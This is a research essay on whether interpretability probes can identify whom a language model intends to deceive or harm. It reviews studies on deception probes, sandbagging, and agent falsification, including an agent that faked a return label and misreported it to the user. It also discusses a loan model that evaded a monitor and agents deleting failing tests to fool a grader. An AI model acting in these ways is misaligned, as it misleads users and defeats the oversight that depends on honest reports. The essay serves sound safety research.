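The transfer is also less reliable than it first seemed. Natarajan and colleagues trained a probe with the same pair of instructions on Gemma 2 9B and tested it on ten sets of honest and deceptive answers. The AUC was 0.984 on a game in which the model is told to lie convincingly, but only 0.518, close to chance, on sandbagging. On one part of the MASK honesty benchmark it was 0.374, which means the probe usually gave the honest answer a higher deception score than the deceptive one.

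The test sets differ in subject, format and the pressure on the model as well as in who is being deceived, and Gemma 2 9B may represent sandbagging less clearly than a larger model would. The results therefore don't establish that deceiving an evaluator has a signal of its own, which the probe missed. Probes trained and tested on the same set reached an AUC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets, so the activations contain enough information to separate the answers within those sets. However, these probes could have used any regular difference between the answers, whether or not it had to do with the listener.

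One of the errors on MASK involves two parties with conflicting interests. The model plays a Boeing spokesperson who is supposed to protect the company's reputation, and an airline executive asks whether Boeing knew about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes. The model answers truthfully, but the probe flags the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may count the truth as deceptive when the assigned role calls for a lie. If so, the probe would be detecting that the model broke Boeing's instructions, even though the executive is the person a lie would have deceived. An auditor who trusted the flag would look for harm to the executive in an answer that served the executive well.

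### Lies of different kinds

Natarajan and colleagues attribute the uneven results to differences between kinds of deception. They took 16 types from an older classification, including white lies, bluffs, forgeries and concealment, wrote a pair of instructions for each, and trained a separate probe with each pair. They then generated test answers for each type and checked whether the matching probe did best on them.

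The matching probe ranked among the top three for 8 of the 16 types. Random ranking would give about three, so the probes pick up something specific, but for the other 8 types several other probes worked better. The matching probe beat the general one in 12 of 16 cases. Some of the strongest results aren't very specific. The evasion probe had an AUC of 0.999 on evasive answers, but many other probes also did very well on them.

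The probes' scores suggest a few shared signals rather than a single signal or sixteen separate ones. The scores for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies were strongly correlated, at 0.84 to 0.97. Most of the other probes fell into two groups with weaker correlations, and the probe for counterfeits belonged to no group.

The most relevant result for identifying a victim is that white lies fall in the first group. People usually tell a white lie to spare the listener's feelings, whereas a forgery usually harms someone. If the signal depended strongly on whether the lie was meant to hurt anyone, the probes for white lies and forgeries should have differed more than they did. This is only indirect evidence, because Natarajan and colleagues did not design the types to compare victims, and a probe may learn little about a lie's purpose when the instruction is attached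 to facts such as those about whales.

None of the 16 types specifies who is deceived. Researchers might be able to make probes for particular listeners in the same way, using one instruction that tells the model to deceive its user and another that tells it to deceive its evaluator. This is plausible because the choice of instructions accounted for 71% of the variation in performance across 2,000 probes, far more than the layer or the training facts. If the user and evaluator probes agreed as closely as those for white lies and forgeries, that would be evidence for a signal of deception that doesn't depend on who is deceived.

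A second way of sorting deception also leaves out the victim. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave agents everyday tasks in simulated apps, such as returning a purchase or tidying an inbox, and put them under pressure, for example with a conflicting order or a broken tool. Another model compared each agent's reports with a record of the agent's actions and classified misleading reports as falsification (a false claim), concealment (leaving out an important fact) or equivocation (evasive wording). The agents only ever deceived the user, so the data can't show whether the signal would change with a different victim.

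Zhang and colleagues also trained separate probes for falsification, concealment and equivocation. On runs by Gemini models, the falsification probe had an AUC of 0.979. With a threshold that gave false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, it caught 21 of the 37 runs that contained a falsification. A detector that combined all three probes caught 14 of 39 deceptive runs at the same false-alarm rate. Only two of the 39 runs lacked a falsification, so these results provide very little evidence about concealment or equivocation.

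The researchers replayed the transcripts through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and read its activations rather than those of the deceiving agents. These activations could show that a report didn't match the preceding events, but they couldn't contain any plan that Gemini had kept out of its text, including one about whom to deceive.

One of the agents' tasks shows that the labels don't record who was deceived. A user asked an agent to return a cabinet and forward the email with the return label to a friend. The attachment was unreadable, so the agent made its own "return label" file, sent it to the friend and told the user that it had sent the printable label. The report is correctly labelled as a falsification, and it deceived the user. But the friend was deceived as well, and a probe could not learn from the labels to distinguish the user, who might lose a refund, from the friend, who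 might try to use a label that no carrier accepts.

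## What would show that a reading names the true victim

To test whether a readout names the right victim, researchers need transcripts whose intended victim they already know. They can at least check who lost money when an agent has carried out its plan. If a monitor stops the plan early, there is no loss to check, and the answer depends on what the model intended.

### Who fixes the intended victim?

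Whoever writes the scenario usually decides who counts as the victim. In one widely used test, a model plays a trading bot and receives a tip that company policy forbids it to use. If it trades on the tip, its boss asks whether it had inside information. Researchers label a denial as deception and the boss as the person deceived. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, doubt that this label is reliable. The model may treat the scenario as an instruction to play a dishonest trader, in which case it deceives nobody, because the real user asked for the performance.

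The model may also be deceiving someone the scenario never mentions. Smith and colleagues showed Gemini 2.5 Pro prompts from the honesty benchmark MASK and asked what job the prompt's author most likely had. Gemini very often suggested an AI safety researcher or an AI engineer, which it rarely did for prompts from real applications. The question itself may have made Gemini suspect a test. But if a model already suspects a test while it is answering, a false statement to the boss could be meant to deceive the boss, the evaluator or nobody.

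The model's written reasoning sometimes identifies the intended victim. An agent that writes "the grader won't check this" shows that it intends to get past the grader, and Smith and colleagues accept such statements as good evidence for current models. But if we relied on these statements alone, we would count every unwritten plan as harmless, even though auditors most need a readout when the model writes nothing down. A probe could also score well by detecting the kind of phrase that produced the labels.

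Researchers can also change the circumstances and see whether the plan changes. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably carrying out a trained response without trying to make Alice believe anything, even though she seems to be the obvious target. Smith and colleagues compare this to a dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play. If the dog keeps whining at an owner who is plainly sceptical, it has more likely learned a habit than worked out what the owner believes.

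For the hidden error in the sales report, researchers could rerun the task without a grader, then with a user who already knows the correct total. If the model hides the error only when a grader is present, the grader is the best candidate for the deceived party. Finding the intended victim takes another step, because a loss can be the aim of a plan or just a side effect that the model accepts. Offering the model an equally easy way to reach its goal without the loss would help show which it is.

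Such reruns can mislead because a new prompt may change more of the model's beliefs than the researchers intended. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim. They interpret this as a changed belief rather than a lie.

Some questions about the victim may have no single right answer. Smith and colleagues adopt the view that a model has a belief to the extent that attributing the belief predicts its behaviour, and several attributions may predict equally well. For example, "the user", "the finance team" and "whoever reads the report" could all fit everything the model does with the sales report. Marking a readout wrong for naming one of them would be unfair, so a good test needs situations where these descriptions refer to different people.

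A game could test a lie detector without anyone having to label individual lies. Smith and colleagues suggest having equally skilled players compete at a game that rewards lying, and giving one of them the detector. If that player wins clearly more than half the time, the detector is providing useful information. The same test could be used for victims by giving one player a reader that names whom an opponent is plotting against. But the reader might learn a shortcut. In Werewolf, hidden werewolves try to eliminate villagers, so a reader that always answered "a villager" would look accurate without reading any plan.

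### What the model has to contain

Correct labels don't help if the model contains nothing consistent for a detector to read. Smith and colleagues point out that a detector can work in new situations only if deception has some regular cause or by-product inside the model. Their example is a chess program that often makes discovered attacks, moves that uncover an attack by another piece. An opponent can learn to expect these moves, yet the program may contain nothing that represents a discovered attack, because each one results from a separate search for the best move.

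A model could repeatedly harm the same party without intending to. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that summarised loan applications. Its training rewarded decisions that favoured certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants of other nationalities in more critical language, which fooled the monitor and harmed those applicants. But the model may only have acquired a habit of writing harsher summaries for some nationalities. If so, a probe for the intended victim should find nothing, even though the victims are easy to identify from outside the model.

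### A false success

Suppose researchers train a probe to identify which of four parties an attacker plans to sabotage: the user, a supplier, the grader or the model. The training prompts are sentences such as "The attacker plans to sabotage the grader." The probe is right 96% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The numbers in this example are invented.

Each prompt mentions only its own victim, so the probe could have earned its high score by learning only which party the text mentions. To test this, the researchers write new prompts in families of four. Every prompt in a family mentions all four parties, but each has a different victim. One version reads "The attacker plans to sabotage the grader and leave the user, the supplier and the model alone", and another reads "The attacker plans to sabotage the user and leave the grader, the supplier and the model alone". A probe that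 detects only mentions gives the same answer to all four versions and is right about one of them, so its score falls to 25%.

Swapping the roles is not enough, because the victim always comes first in these sentences. The table shows how four probes with the same initial score would do as the tests get harder. In the last column, the parties also get new names, such as "client" for the user and "examiner" for the grader.

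| What the probe has learned | Only the victim mentioned | All four mentioned, victim first | All four mentioned, order varied | Order varied, new names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which party the text mentions | 96% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Which party comes first | 96% | 95% | 25% | 25% |
| A separate pattern for each familiar victim | 96% | 95% | 94% | 25% |
| Who the victim is in general | 96% | 95% | 94% | 93% |

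With 400 prompts, a probe at chance will usually score between about 21% and 29%, so small differences from 25% mean little. The probe for doctors and nurses behaved much like the one in the third row.

The same families of prompts could help decide between the three views. If a sparse autoencoder's labelled features identified the victim in all four versions, the first view would be wrong about that dictionary. If those features failed but a trained probe succeeded, even on names it wasn't trained on, that would support the second view. A verbalizer that makes up a victim from the general theme would be right in about one of the four versions, so a much higher score would support the third view.

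### How much a probe reads from the words

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, show how easily a probe can pass a test for the wrong reason. Their probes were more than 98% accurate at separating malicious requests from ordinary ones, but a classifier that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well. They then replaced the harmful content but kept the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes flagged 63 to 92% of these harmless versions as malicious. Rewording the harmless versions removed most of the false alarms, so the probes had largely learned how malicious requests are phrased.

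Training on better-matched examples helps. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes for harmful requests on four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Both the harmless and the harmful training prompts contained alarming words, as in "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?" On kinds of prompts held out from training, the probes had an AUC of 0.88 to 0.93, compared with 0.73 for the best text-only classifier.

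On prompts from another benchmark, the probes' AUC fell to between 0.67 and 0.84, compared with 0.64 for the text classifier. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29 to 42% of benign prompts that sounded harmful, but at most 3% of ordinary instructions. Harmful-sounding wording therefore caused many false alarms, although some of those prompts may be mislabelled, because the benchmark's moderation decided which prompts were benign. A victim reader with the same weakness could name a victim when there is no harmful plan.

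The threshold did not carry over to the new prompts either. The one that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in the first benchmark caught only 19 to 34% of the toxic prompts in the second. The victim reader described earlier abstains when no party scores above 0.5, and that threshold could fail in the same way on a new kind of transcript.

A text-only baseline that counts single words can't distinguish the four versions in a family, because they all use the same words. But only one contains the phrase "sabotage the grader", so a classifier that counts three-word phrases could still identify the victim. Researchers would have to vary the grammar until no short phrase reveals the victim.

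Researchers should also compare the probe with a language model that reads the text, since a probe may detect more than words and still add nothing to what a good reader can infer. Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) made this comparison in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, using harmful responses from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Two text monitors had AUCs of 0.995 and 0.996, and four kinds of probe ranged from 0.965 to 0.982. The probes need much less compute, but a text monitor would probably be the better choice when the transcript openly identifies the victim. The case for reading internals is strongest for plans that the text doesn't reveal, but these are also the hardest to label.

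### Memorised labels and unnamed overseers

A probe can also memorise. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, test for this by giving each word a random label and training the probe to predict the labels. Since the labels mean nothing, the probe can succeed only by learning them word by word. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

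For a victim probe, the control task could assign each verb a random party as its label, so that "overcharge" is always labeled "grader" and "mislead" is always labeled "supplier". If the probe correctly predicts 90% of the real victims and 85% of the random labels, its selectivity is only 5 percentage points, and its accuracy on real victims is weak evidence about the model. A probe that scored 80% on real victims and 30% on random labels would be more convincing.

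Hewitt and Liang found that popular probes on ELMo, an early language model, were not selective when tested on grammar. Probes on its first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on its second, but much less selective. Choosing a layer by probe accuracy could therefore favour the one where the probe memorises best.

Research on computer code shows that several of these controls are practical. *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (2026) examines the roles of variables in programs, using 1,698 pairs in which an edit changed a variable's role. Giving the variables neutral names affected the probes only modestly, so the probes weren't relying mainly on informative names. But surface cues still predicted the role labels, which is a reason to include a text-only baseline even after renaming.

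A test needs different controls when the prompt doesn't mention an overseer. Suppose an agent edits a log, and the only hint of an overseer in the prompt is that runs with clean logs go into service, which implies that someone or something checks them. In a matching prompt, the system deletes all logs unread. If a probe outputs "overseer" in both cases, it has probably learned to associate log editing with overseers. If it outputs "overseer" only in the first, that is better evidence that it identifies the intended victim, though the researchers would also have to rule out that it is responding to the phrase "go into service".

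The model may still think an overseer is present in the matching prompt. Gemini's guesses about who writes test prompts suggest that a model may suspect a researcher is watching, regardless of what the logs are for. A probe that output "overseer" in both cases could then be right, but the researchers would mark it wrong. Realistic prompts would reduce this problem, since Gemini seldom guessed that a safety researcher had written them.

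### Exchanging the internal states

A probe that passes all these tests could still read a copy of the information that the model doesn't use, as Bogdan and Lindsey's probe sometimes did. To find out what a plan depends on, researchers have to change the internal state and see whether the plan changes.

Suppose an agent has to make up a shortfall, and it tends to overcharge whichever customer is less likely to notice. In version A, Dana checks every bill and Omar never does. In version B, Omar checks every bill and Dana never does. The words are the same, but the agent usually overcharges Omar in A and Dana in B. The test has four steps:

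1. Run both versions many times without interference to confirm that the agent chooses different victims.
2. Record an activation from each version after the agent has read about the customers and before it acts.
3. Replace the part of A's activation that the readout uses with the same part of B's.
4. Let the agent continue and record whom it overcharges. Then do the reverse.

If the columns of a matrix U are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span what the readout uses, the third step is:

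h_A → h_A − UUᵀh_A + UUᵀh_B

The subtraction and addition replace what the readout would detect in A with what it would detect in B. Swapping all the activations at every token would prove very little, because the agent would then be running version B.

Suppose the agent overcharges Omar in 90% of runs of A and 10% of runs of B, and the exchange lowers the rate in A to 26%. The exchange then produces 80% of the difference between the versions, since (90 − 26)/(90 − 10) = 0.8. These numbers are also invented.

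Three checks are needed before crediting the readout:

- Exchanging random directions of the same number should change little.
- The agent should act through account numbers that it looks up later, since the exchange might otherwise just make it more likely to write "Dana".
- When asked who checks the bills in version A, the agent should still answer "Dana". If it now says "Omar", the exchange has changed its beliefs about the customers, and the new victim merely follows from them.

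Researchers should also swap the whole activation at the same token to test whether an edit there can change the plan at all. The table shows how to interpret the two results together.

| Exchange of the whole activation | Exchange of the readout's part | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Victim changes | Victim changes | The agent uses what the readout reads to choose the victim |
| Victim changes | Victim stays the same | What decides the victim at this token lies mostly outside the readout |
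| Victim stays the same | Victim stays the same | The choice may depend on other tokens or layers, so the readout remains untested |

A positive result would justify trusting the readout in situations like the one tested. It wouldn't show that the agent wanted to hurt Dana, since the agent only needed someone who wouldn't notice. It also wouldn't show that the readout works for an overseer the text never names.

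The meaning of a null result depends on how sensitive the test was. Dawlah and colleagues therefore set thresholds in advance and allow four verdicts: positive binding, an effect no different from the controls, a clean negative, and a failure that can't be interpreted because the edit was too weak. Only a clean negative, with an effect close to zero and little uncertainty, counts as evidence that the binding is absent. Their own result was no different from the controls, so it doesn't count as evidence of absence.

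No experiment described so far swaps internal states between two versions of a harmful plan. The closest edits changed which country a person lived in or turned a reward into a penalty. The follow-up Dawlah and colleagues propose doesn't involve harmful plans either.

The test is hard to run because it needs a model that often forms harmful plans and chooses the victim itself. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never attempted blackmail in the unmodified scenario, so there was no plan to redirect. Researchers could train a model to overcharge customers who don't check their bills, but it might learn a reflex like the one triggered by "Alice". The exchange could then change whom the model overcharges without showing that the model had planned anything.

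Smith and colleagues are more hopeful about agents that cheat on complex tasks without being told to, because the agents' actions offer evidence of what they are trying to do. If an agent deletes a failing test, for example, researchers can rerun the task with and without a grader to see whether it deletes the test again. Such cases would be a more natural place to try the exchange, although the researchers would still have to establish that the agent was deceiving the grader and hadn't just learned that deleting tests makes errors go away.
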